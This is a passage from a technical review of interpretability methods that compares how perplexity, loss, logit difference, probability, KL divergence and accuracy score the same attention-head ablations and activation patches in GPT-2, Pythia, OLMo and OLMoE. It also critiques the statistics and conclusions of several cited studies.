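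Reporting the change in log-perplexity avoids this dependence, since it equals the change in loss up to the base of the logarithm. In *TensorSLM*, Xu, Xu and Mandic (2025) compress the embedding tables of small GPT-2 and Cerebras-GPT models and divide the rise in log-perplexity by the amount of compression to compare models of different sizes. Absolute rises in perplexity are less of a problem within one model. All the heads that Bali and colleagues ablated in a given model share a baseline, so ranking them by the rise in perplexity or in loss gives the same order. The strength of a linear correlation can still differ, because perplexity is exponential in loss, which stretches the largest effects.

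The result also depends on whether a study averages losses or perplexities. If two documents of equal length have average losses of 1 and 3 nats, their joint perplexity is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but the mean of their separate perplexities is 11.4, because the harder document dominates. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compares perplexities for single tokens, short chunks and whole documents, and finds that they vary most for single tokens. A study that averages perplexities over tokens or short prompts can therefore report a very different number from one that averages the loss first, even with the same model and text.

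A few tokens can account for much of a text's perplexity. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) finds that a small number of extreme values dominate token-level perplexity on program code, and that some of these may reflect rare tokens rather than real difficulty. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in a few pivotal words and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. On the DUST test set, the pivotal words were consistently the largest source and sometimes accounted for the whole difference. On a test of stereotypes, they accounted for up to half, and the full stops also contributed. Neither paper is about ablation, but the same arithmetic applies. A change in perplexity doesn't identify the tokens responsible, and finding them requires the loss at each position before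 and after the ablation.

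## Tests that keep the intervention fixed and change the measure

The algebra shows that two measures can disagree about the same ablation, but not how often they do in a trained model. To find out, researchers can intervene once and score the same outputs in several ways. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made what they believe was the first systematic comparison of this kind. They worked mostly with versions of GPT-2, and their largest model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

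Zhang and Nanda used denoising, which restores activations in a corrupted run rather than removing them from a clean one. They corrupted some prompts by token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones, so a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower becomes one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They corrupted others with Gaussian noise, which keeps the words but adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent them. They scored each patch by the rise in the correct answer's probability and by the rise in the logit difference. They divided the rise in the logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. When looking for attention heads, they also used the fall in KL divergence from the clean run.

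### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues argued that GPT models retrieve facts in their early-middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda retested this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. At each token position, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and added up the effects over all layers. They divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

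| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under token replacement, the last subject token had more than four times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 22% more when measured by logit difference. Under Gaussian noise, the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Changing the measure altered the ratio of the last token's effect to the middle tokens' effect by a factor of 3.5 under token replacement and 2.3 under noise. Changing the corruption method altered it by a factor of 2.5 for probability and 1.6 for logit difference. GPT-J showed the same tendency.

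Zhang and Nanda don't explain this gap, but the softmax probably accounts for much of it. Each prompt in a pair also served as the corrupted version of the other, and GPT-2 XL's logit for the right answer was on average 6.85 higher than its logit for the other prompt's answer. In a corrupted run, the right answer therefore starts about 6.85 logits behind. If we ignore all other tokens, restoring a quarter of the logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs raises the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 3%, while restoring half raises it to 50%. The second patch is twice as effective by logit difference and about 16 times as effective by probability. Probability can thus exaggerate the lead of the position with the largest effects.

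The choice of layer depended more on the corruption. Under Gaussian noise, the effect of restoring the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16, but under token replacement neither measure showed a prominent peak. Restoring several layers together also raised the peak. With Gaussian noise and probability as the measure, the peaks for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Meng and colleagues had combined noise, probability and windows of layers, which makes factual recall look considerably more concentrated than the alternatives do.

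### Which heads each measure detects

For the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda restored one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small and averaged the effects over 500 sentences. They corrupted only the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

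| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
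| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Under token replacement, the measures disagree only on head 11.10, one of two negative heads, which make the model less likely to predict the correct name. They disagree more under noise. Head 0.10 appears harmful by both probability and KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps the model detect the repeated name.

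Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never does. On clean sentences, the heads that copy the correct name into the answer put 58% of their attention on that name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring four earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference under token replacement but only about half of it under noise. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that the set of important components in GPT-2 small shifts as the noise grows.

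None of the six combinations detected heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three main heads that copy the correct name. Corrupting the two names in the first clause instead made all three detectable by logit difference. For these heads, the choice of words to corrupt therefore mattered more than the choice of measure.

On two other tasks with token replacement, probability detected only some of the heads that logit difference detected. For completing a range of years, logit difference detected five heads and probability three. For completing the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer model, logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position, KL divergence three, and probability two. Those two usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had already identified them as central. Probability may thus be adequate for finding the main contributors but not all contributors.

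### How probability can hide a harmful head

Zhang and Nanda's explanation for the missing head is simple. After token replacement, the average probability of the original correct name was only 0.03. A harmful head can't push a probability below zero, so its average effect can't be lower than −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the detection threshold at

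$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

To pass the threshold, a head has to remove at least 90% of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it removed nearly three quarters. If every sentence had started at the average probability, that would be a drop of about 1.3 nats in log-probability, which is not small. Under Gaussian noise, the correct name started at a probability of 0.13, and both negative heads passed the threshold.

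This case depends partly on the cutoff, since head 11.10 lay about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. A harsher corruption gives stronger evidence. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference detected both.

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the names in the first clause, KL divergence also failed to reveal either negative head, under both token replacement and noise. A floor can't explain this, because KL divergence depends on log-probabilities, which can fall without limit. Zhang and Nanda give no other explanation, so their recommendation of logit difference is better supported than the idea that any measure of the whole distribution would work.

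Researchers can also introduce a floor into the logit difference. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), which develops confidence intervals for patching experiments, limits each recovery score to the range from 0 to 1. Its statistical method requires a bounded score, but a lower limit of 0 gives a harmful component the same score as one that does nothing. A range that extended below zero would avoid this. *Beyond Patching* reports the difference between two probabilities, which runs from −1 to 1. This measure is also less affected by the floor, because a harmful component can raise the wrong answer's probability as well as lower the right one's.

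### From restoring to removing

These results don't transfer directly to ablation, because an ablation starts from an intact run, in which GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of about 48%. Removing a harmful head should raise that probability, which has plenty of room to rise. In ablation, probability is instead likely to miss effects when it is already close to 100%, where it saturates. Zhang and Nanda left patching in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, for future work.

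Restoring and removing a component also measure different quantities, even with the same score. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the difference for an idealised network in which components add to the output and don't respond to one another. Let $c(x)$ be what a component adds to the logit difference on prompt $x$. Patching its value from prompt A into prompt B, and deleting it on prompt B, change the logit difference by

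$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = c(A) - c(B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{delete}} = -c(B)$$

Patching a head measures how much its contribution differs between two prompts, while deleting it measures the size of its contribution on one. A head that adds 3 to the logit difference on both prompts therefore has no effect when patched but a large effect when deleted. Patching can also have the larger effect. Suppose two heads each add 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else contributes, so the logit difference on B is −1. Patching either head from A raises it to 0.5 and flips the answer, but deleting either head raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher could therefore conclude that each head is decisive from patching alone, or dispensable from deletion alone. Mean ablation falls between the two, because it replaces $c(B)$ with an average over other prompts.

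Khemais shows that neither quantity limits the other, and illustrates the theory with small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Real components also respond to one another, which adds another difference between the two quantities. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that patching can change a response even when other components would have preserved it after ablation, and that a successful patch doesn't prove the chosen heads could do the task on their own, since the rest of the model is still running. Ablation gives more direct evidence of what would happen without a component, while patching is usually better for finding which component carries a particular piece of information.

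### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and tested the model on two tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four common words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it has to add two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang computed both accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer, supplying the correct earlier tokens when an answer had more than one token.

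| Task | Accuracy | Mean log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99.5% | −0.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.0% | −7.44 |

Log-probability can rise or fall on both tasks. Accuracy can't fall any further on the arithmetic task, and on the copying task it falls only if a removal is strong enough to change the top-ranked word. The mean log-probability of −0.83 on the copying task corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, so the correct word usually ranked first but was not nearly certain.

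Huang ranked the heads by log-probability on 100 copying examples, selected the top five and tested them on another 100. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability on the new examples by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the selected set. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of examples had a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang reports accuracy only for the intact model, so the experiment shows how little accuracy could have changed, but not how many of these effects would have left it unchanged.

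The floor matters most when a researcher asks whether the heads are specific to copying. Arithmetic accuracy was already at the floor, so removing the heads could not lower it, and any loss in copying would look entirely specific. Measured by log-probability, removing the five heads lowered performance by 0.139 nats more on copying than on arithmetic, which implies a drop of about 0.27 nats on arithmetic. Random sets of heads produced a gap at least that large fairly often (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task, and there the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads clearly affect copying, but some or all of the damage may be general disruption.

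On the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test, with a gap of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Copying accuracy was 90.0%, so the ceiling effect was less severe, but arithmetic accuracy was again zero. Both models belong to the same family. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs that did not occur in training.

Huang found a more basic error in existing ablation code. In GPT-2, an attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's section before the multiplication. The faulty code zeroed a section of the same size afterwards, when every section already contained contributions from all the heads. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two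 methods shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap. No measure can correct this, because the error is in the intervention. A simple safeguard is to check, as Huang's tests do, that the code changes only the chosen head's section.

### Graded effects and flipped answers

A patch can remove half of the model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured both effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause, with the aim of making the model prefer the repeated name. Their main measure was the fractional decrease in logit difference:

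$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}}}$$

The measure is 0% when a patch has no effect and 100% when the patch makes the two names equally likely. Another measure was the share of answers that flipped.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction within that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
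| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the stream, derived from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The original logit difference averages about 3.5. After a decrease of 46.7%, the correct name is still ahead by nearly 1.9 logits, so the answer rarely flips. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to the same signal. Three components that each shift the preference by half would together reliably change the answer, but a count of flipped answers could score each one near zero when tested individually.

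The average decrease in logit difference can exceed 100% even when most answers don't flip. The last direction in the table had an average decrease of 111.5% but flipped only 45.1% of answers. A minority of sentences with very large decreases can raise the average, especially if their original logit differences were small, because each decrease is calculated as a fraction of the original difference.

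The 46.7% effect was also the paper's main example of a misleading result. Makelov and colleagues had used optimisation to find a direction in the MLP layer that changed the answer when patched. It combined a direction that differed between the two sentences but couldn't affect the layer's output with one that could affect the output but hardly varied between sentences. Patching along their sum used the variation in the first to activate the second, which the model doesn't normally do. The logit difference measured a real change in the output, but it couldn't show whether the model ordinarily uses the combined direction. A researcher who looked only at the 4.2% of flipped answers might have correctly dismissed the direction, but for the wrong reason.

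### The case for logit difference, and its limits

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, arguing that logits are closer to how a transformer works. For example, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever other patches are in place, but its effect on probability is not fixed. They acknowledge that this argument fails when a component's output depends on the current logit difference.

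They also distinguish between searching for components and confirming a finished explanation. A search needs a graded measure that gives partial credit. To confirm an explanation, researchers intervene on many components together and expect a nearly yes-or-no result, so accuracy can be suitable, especially since they often wanted to explain whether the model answers correctly.

Logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare against, which isn't always available. Gaussian noise doesn't provide one, so Zhang and Nanda had to take it from the matching token-replacement prompt. When there are many wrong answers, the result depends on how a study combines their logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten levels of stated confidence and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original level. If the logit of one alternative rises by 3, the mean rises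 by only a third of a logit, even though that alternative may now rank first. The paper also reports how often the first token changes, which would reveal such a case.

Adding up logits instead of averaging them causes another problem. For the task with years, Zhang and Nanda subtracted the summed logits of all earlier years from those of all later years. If the starting year ends in 45, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so raising every logit by 1 would increase the score by 9 without changing any prediction. Subtracting the mean logits instead would prevent this.

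Logit difference also does not reflect damage that leaves the gap between the two chosen tokens unchanged, such as when an ablation lowers the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally. This is a greater concern for zero ablation than for patching between two similar prompts, which is more selective. When a component is removed, it seems sensible to report the log-probability of the correct answer or the KL divergence alongside the logit difference.

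### Larger models and newer comparisons

There appears to be no direct repeat of Zhang and Nanda's comparison between logit difference and probability on a larger recent model. The nearest check is in *Weight Patching* (2026), which locates the components that Llama-3.1-8B uses for an instruction-following task. It compares KL divergence with a measure of how similar the model's internal vectors are, and the two highlight nearly the same heads and MLP neurons. This agreement is reassuring about KL divergence, but the check covers only one task.

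An internal measure and an output measure may not agree. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* got significantly worse results when it chose layers by cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) than when it used KL divergence or perplexity.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared measures on whole circuits, which are subsets of components that researchers claim carry out a behaviour. They made many alternatives to four published circuits from pretrained language models by swapping some components for others while keeping the size the same. They then ran each circuit with the rest of the model's signals replaced, and computed KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference from the same runs. They also tested how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer on 100 new prompts or, in the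 task with years, a valid answer. All three measures sometimes gave the better score to the circuit that did worse on this test.

KL divergence gave a better score to the worse of two altered circuits in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task, when the replacement activations came from other prompts. The average loss from choosing by KL divergence was small, at 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points. Some of these reversals are expected, because a circuit can match the output distribution more closely overall and still get more answers wrong near the decision threshold. Chance may also contribute, since the general bound that Asiaee uses allows a score from 100 independent prompts to be off by up to 14 points at 95% confidence, although comparing two circuits on the same prompts is more precise.

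Changing the replacement values mattered much more. On the task with years, the share of wrong choices based on KL divergence rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when Geng and colleagues used zeros instead of activations from other prompts, and the average loss was about 25 points. The comparison somewhat favours activations from other prompts, since the separate test also used them. Still, a loss of that size is hard to attribute to chance or a few answers near the threshold.

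## Logit and loss changes from the same removal on ordinary text

Ordinary text has no designated wrong answer to compare with the correct one, so researchers who want a logit measure usually record the target logit alone. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports the target logit, loss and accuracy at the same positions after removing groups of heads from three language models. In one model, the average target logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05 nats.

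### Removals in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLPs, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

Xu tested whether heads that focus their attention at the same times form a circuit. For each of 2,000 passages, Xu took the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position and noted whether it was above that head's median. A statistical model estimated which heads tended to be above their medians together, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups, both without using the model's predictions. For each test, Xu chose one group and zeroed its heads, then did the same to five random sets of equal size. A group passed if removing it raised the loss and lowered both accuracy and the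 target logit, and if at least one of these changes differed clearly from those produced by the random sets.

The tests used natural text and sequences of random tokens, with one prediction scored per passage. In each random sequence, a pair AB appeared once and A appeared again at the end, so that a model could predict B by copying.

| Model and input | Heads removed | Change in target logit | Change in loss | Accuracy | Implied change in log-normaliser |
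|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | −1.57 | +1.85 | 1.0% to 0.25% | +0.28 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | −0.64 | +2.69 | not given | +2.05 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | −4.88 | +1.44 | 27.8% to 10.4% | −3.44 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | −3.00 | +0.05 | 27.9% to 21.1% | −2.95 |
| OLMoE, natural, discovery subset | 22 | −1.52 | −0.65 | down 1.7 points | −2.17 |
| OLMoE, natural, all other passages | 22 | +0.24 | −1.25 | up 1.2 points | −1.01 |

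Xu doesn't report the last column, the change in the log-normaliser. Loss is the log-normaliser minus the target logit, so this change is the sum of the changes in loss and target logit.

The two measures rank the four tests on the ordinary transformers in nearly opposite order. By target logit, the removal did the most damage to OLMo on natural text, followed by Pythia on natural text, OLMo on synthetic text and Pythia on synthetic text. By loss, it did the most damage to Pythia on synthetic text and the least to Pythia on natural text.

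In Pythia's synthetic test, the target logit fell by only 0.64. The other 2.05 nats of the loss increase, about three quarters of the total, came from higher logits for wrong tokens, which measuring only the target logit would miss. The loss ended at 12.61 nats. Spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give 10.8, so the damaged model was often confident in the wrong token.

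### What happened to the rival tokens

On natural text the error runs the other way, because the log-normaliser fell. Let $p_v$ be the intact model's probability for token $v$ and $a_v$ the change in its logit. At any position, the probability-weighted average of the logit changes can't exceed the change in the log-normaliser:

$$\sum_v p_v a_v \;\le\; \log\sum_v p_v e^{a_v}$$

Averaged over positions, the right-hand side is about −2.95 in Pythia and −3.44 in OLMo. The logits of tokens to which the intact model gave high probability therefore fell by at least that much on average. This average includes the correct token, but an incorrect token ranked first at 72% of positions in both models, so the logits of the leading incorrect tokens almost certainly fell too.

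In Pythia, the target logit fell by 3.00, but the correct token's typical probability (the geometric mean) only went from 0.26% to 0.25%. If the log-normaliser had stayed the same, that probability would have fallen to a twentieth of its original value. In OLMo, the target logit fell by 4.88 and the typical probability went from 0.24% to 0.06%. This is serious damage, but still far less than the logit drop alone would have caused.

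Pythia's accuracy fell by 6.8 points, or 136 of the 2,000 predictions, so the removal did more than shift every logit equally. A hypothetical case with two positions, each with only two plausible tokens, shows how all three results can occur together.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact logits, correct token and rival | 12 and 11.5 | 12 and 18 | |
| Ablated logits, correct token and rival | 9 and 9.5 | 9 and 14.6 | |
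| Change in target logit | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Change in log-normaliser | −2.50 | −3.40 | −2.95 |
| Change in loss | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Accuracy | 1 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0.5 to 0 |

At the first position, the correct token drops from narrowly ahead of a competing token to behind it, so the model's prediction becomes wrong and the loss rises by half a nat. At the second, the model was already confidently wrong and becomes slightly less so, which lowers the loss by nearly as much. The average loss therefore barely changes, even though the model has lost a correct prediction. The fall in the target logit overstates the harm because the competing token's logit falls by most of the same amount.

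We can't tell from the published averages whether Pythia's predictions got worse where the model had been right and better where it had been wrong. We would need the loss at each position to find out.

### Did later layers rebuild the output?

Xu explains the Pythia result differently. The nine heads are in the first four layers, and Xu proposes that later layers partly reconstruct what the heads contributed, so the loss hardly changes even though the correct token's logit falls sharply. Xu calls this a "downstream-redundancy signature" and measures it by dividing the change in the correct token's logit by the change in loss. The ratio is about 60 for Pythia and 3.4 for OLMo, from which Xu concludes that Pythia does about 18 times as much reconstruction.

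The problem with this explanation is that Xu measured the target logit at the model's final output, after every later layer had run. If those layers had rebuilt the heads' contribution, the target logit should have recovered along with the loss, but it was still 3.00 lower than before the removal.

Part of the confusion may come from a slip in terminology. Xu writes that the correct token's mean log-probability dropped by 3.00, but that was the drop in the raw logit, which doesn't measure confidence by itself. The loss rose by only 0.05, so the mean log-probability, which is the negative of the loss, dropped by 0.05.

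A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. Later layers might have responded to the removal by lowering the competing logits, which would limit the rise in loss without restoring the target logit. Testing for this self-repair would require holding the later layers at their original outputs while removing the nine heads. If the loss then rose by much more than 0.05 nats, the later layers must have been compensating. Xu didn't run this test, and the averages are equally consistent with a shared fall in the logits.

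The ratio of 60 is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the loss had risen by 0.10 nats instead of 0.05, the ratio would have been 30, and at 0.02 nats it would have been 150. Xu doesn't report how much the change varied between positions. If its standard deviation was 2 nats, the standard error over 2,000 positions would be about 0.045 nats, so even the sign of the average change would be uncertain.

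### Lower loss with a lower target logit

In OLMoE, clustering revealed almost no structure in natural text until Xu sorted the passages by how the router had handled them. In one of the four resulting subsets, which had 637 passages, clustering produced a group of 22 heads across eight layers. Xu then removed these heads and compared the effect on that subset with the effect on the other 1,363 passages.

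Within the discovery subset, removing the group lowered the loss by 0.65 nats and the target logit by 1.52. Under Xu's criteria, removing a real circuit must raise the loss and lower the target logit, so only the logit changed in the required direction. However, Xu calls the fall in the target logit a "wrong-direction effect" too, and argues that no choice of measure could make the group qualify as a circuit.

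The choice of measure matters here. The fall in OLMoE's target logit had a z-score of −2.97 relative to the random sets, while the group in OLMo's synthetic test passed with −2.68. If the target logit is given the most weight, as Xu later advised, the evidence for a circuit is stronger in OLMoE than in the OLMo case that Xu accepted. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, close to the average for random sets (z = −0.22), so it adds little evidence.

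The two measures conflict because the log-normaliser fell by 2.17, more than the target logit did, so the correct token's typical probability nearly doubled. On the other passages, the target logit rose slightly and the correct token's typical probability increased about three and a half times, from 0.05% to 0.17%. In both cases, loss better reflects how much probability the model assigned to the text.

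Xu's main conclusion, that the 22 heads are probably not a circuit for this subset, can still hold despite the inconsistency. Removing them lowered the average loss and had an unremarkable effect on accuracy. But the lower loss is weaker evidence against a circuit than Xu suggests, because removing heads can damage a real function at some positions and still lower the average loss by making the model less overconfident at others.

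### A high baseline and helpful random removals

It is reasonable to suspect overconfidence because the models did poorly on the natural text before Xu removed anything. Pythia's loss was 5.96 nats (a perplexity of 386), OLMo's was 6.03, and OLMoE's was about 6.55 over the full set. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, with 2.9 million parameters, reached 3.38 nats on its own test text. Its smaller vocabulary of 4,096 tokens makes each prediction easier, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a model more than 300 times larger to do better than 6 nats on ordinary English.

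The near-identical losses in Pythia and OLMo suggest that the batch of text caused the high loss. Xu took the batch from an earlier project. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) describes that project's natural text as passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, restricted to positions where the next token had already appeared in the passage. That restriction should make the predictions easier, if anything. The later paper, however, describes its batch as derived from the Pile, a different collection. Xu doesn't explain the high loss, which could come from an unusual selection of positions or an error in pairing positions with target tokens.

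The loss is unevenly distributed across positions. The models ranked the correct token first at 28% of positions, where the loss was presumably low. If so, the loss at the other positions must have averaged around 8 nats, which means the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 3,000 there.

Removing each of the five random sets of heads in OLMo lowered the loss by 0.07 to 0.18 nats, and removing the five sets in Pythia lowered it by 0.24 nats on average. In the example with two positions, shrinking the gap between the two logits by a tenth at each position would lower the average loss by 0.29 nats without changing any answer. Removing random heads could lower the loss in a similar way if it weakens the evidence that separates the leading tokens.

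Another possibility is that many heads push the models towards wrong answers at these positions, which is how Xu interprets the result in OLMoE. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), a study of Llama 3 models, classifies heads by whether they help with a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu found five heads in Pythia whose removal raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4% on a task that asks which city a named person lives in. But those five heads were a selected set, and it would be surprising if every random set of ten heads in OLMo were specifically harmful, so a general loss of overconfidence seems more likely.

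To separate these explanations, one could divide the intact model's logits by the constant that minimizes loss on this text, then check whether random removals still lower the loss. If they don't, the earlier improvement was probably only a correction for overconfidence.

Removing the nine chosen heads raised Pythia's loss by 0.05 nats, while removing nine random heads lowered it by 0.24. The loss was therefore about 0.29 nats higher after removing the chosen nine than after removing a typical nine. This difference is still small next to the 1.56 nats in OLMo, but it is nearly six times the 0.05 on which Xu bases the claim of redundancy.

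### Z-scores from five random controls

Xu compares tests mainly by z-score, which divides the group's excess effect by the spread of the random effects:

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{SD}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

A large z-score can come from a large effect or from random sets of heads whose removal changes the loss by similar amounts. In OLMo, removing five heads on synthetic text raised the loss by 1.85 nats, with a z-score of 1.83. Removing ten on natural text raised it by 1.44 nats, with a z-score of 36.4. The standard deviation of the effects of removing random sets was 0.69 in the first test and 0.043 in the second. Xu points out that the z-score of 36.4 partly reflects this small spread and shouldn't count as a stronger effect.

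The same caution applies to comparing measures in Pythia, where the z-score was 1.95 for loss and −52.5 for the target logit, a gap that Xu treats as a finding about the model's architecture. Each z-score divides a change by how much five random sets happened to vary on that measure, so the ratio between the scores depends on that variation. If the random losses in Pythia had varied as little as those in OLMo, the same change in loss would have had a z-score of about 6.7.

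Five draws also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the random effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the z-score of 1.95 might correspond to between 0.7 and 3.3 true standard deviations. Under a normal distribution with a known spread, a score that high would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time. Accounting for the mean and the spread both being estimated from five draws raises the probability to about 7.5%. Even without assuming a normal distribution, a sixth random set has a one in six chance of doing more damage than any of the first five, so Xu's observation that no random set matched the group is weak evidence by itself.

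Xu's earlier work shows how unreliable a few random draws can be. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed random heads from Pythia and tested it on the synthetic copying task, where its accuracy was normally 4.05%. The first random set raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight more sets gave an average of 8.02%, with results from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent reason for the increases. In the companion paper, the task was to continue a sequence such as the days of the week. Removing five selected heads from Pythia lowered accuracy by 38 points. One random set lowered it by 3.4 points, which made the selected heads look about 11 times as important. Over ten random sets, the average drop was 21 points, which reduced the ratio to 1.8.

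The layers the random heads come from also matter. In OLMo, all five random sets for the synthetic test came from layer 0, the same layer as the chosen heads. For natural text, the general protocol drew random heads from anywhere in the network outside the chosen group. OLMo has 256 heads in 16 layers, and the ten chosen heads were all in layers 0 and 1, so a random set of ten would contain, on average, fewer than one head from those layers.

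Heads in the first layer appear to be unusually important, even when chosen at random. On the sequence task, Xu found that removing five selected heads from OLMo's layer 0 lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, while removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by an average of 57.5 points. Some of the effect in OLMo's natural-text test may therefore come from the layers rather than the particular heads. Removing random sets of heads from layers 0 and 1 would have tested this.

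*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similarly large differences between types of control in tests that remove groups of heads and run the models on repeated blocks of random tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the measured effect. Removing a size-matched set, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%, while removing a random set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%. The layer-matched set wasn't a clean control because the group was so large that half of the set (222 heads) had to come from the group itself. In GPT-Neo, removing the layer-matched set destroyed 97.1% and removing the size-matched set destroyed 63.5%. A claim that removing a group does more damage than removing random heads is hard to judge without knowing which heads were eligible for the random set.

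### Which measure to trust on ordinary text

Xu recommends first checking that all three measures move in the expected direction, then giving most weight to the target logit, using accuracy as support and treating loss as a conservative minimum. That check is sensible and would have exposed the conflict in OLMoE. Giving most weight to the target logit is harder to defend. Xu argues that it tracks confidence in the correct prediction and avoids the averaging that can hide damage in the loss, but the target logit is also averaged over the same positions, and its fall on natural text was largely shared with other tokens.

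The case for accuracy is stronger in these tests because a shared shift can't affect it, and because it separated the chosen heads from random ones when the loss did not. Xu tested checkpoints from earlier in training, removing heads that would attend mainly to the first token by the end of training. In OLMoE after 209, 419 and 838 billion training tokens, the loss z-scores were between −0.3 and −0.1, so by that measure these heads looked no more important than random ones. The accuracy z-scores were between −4.9 and −6.1. In OLMo after 2 billion tokens, the z-scores were 0.4 for loss and −6.1 for accuracy.

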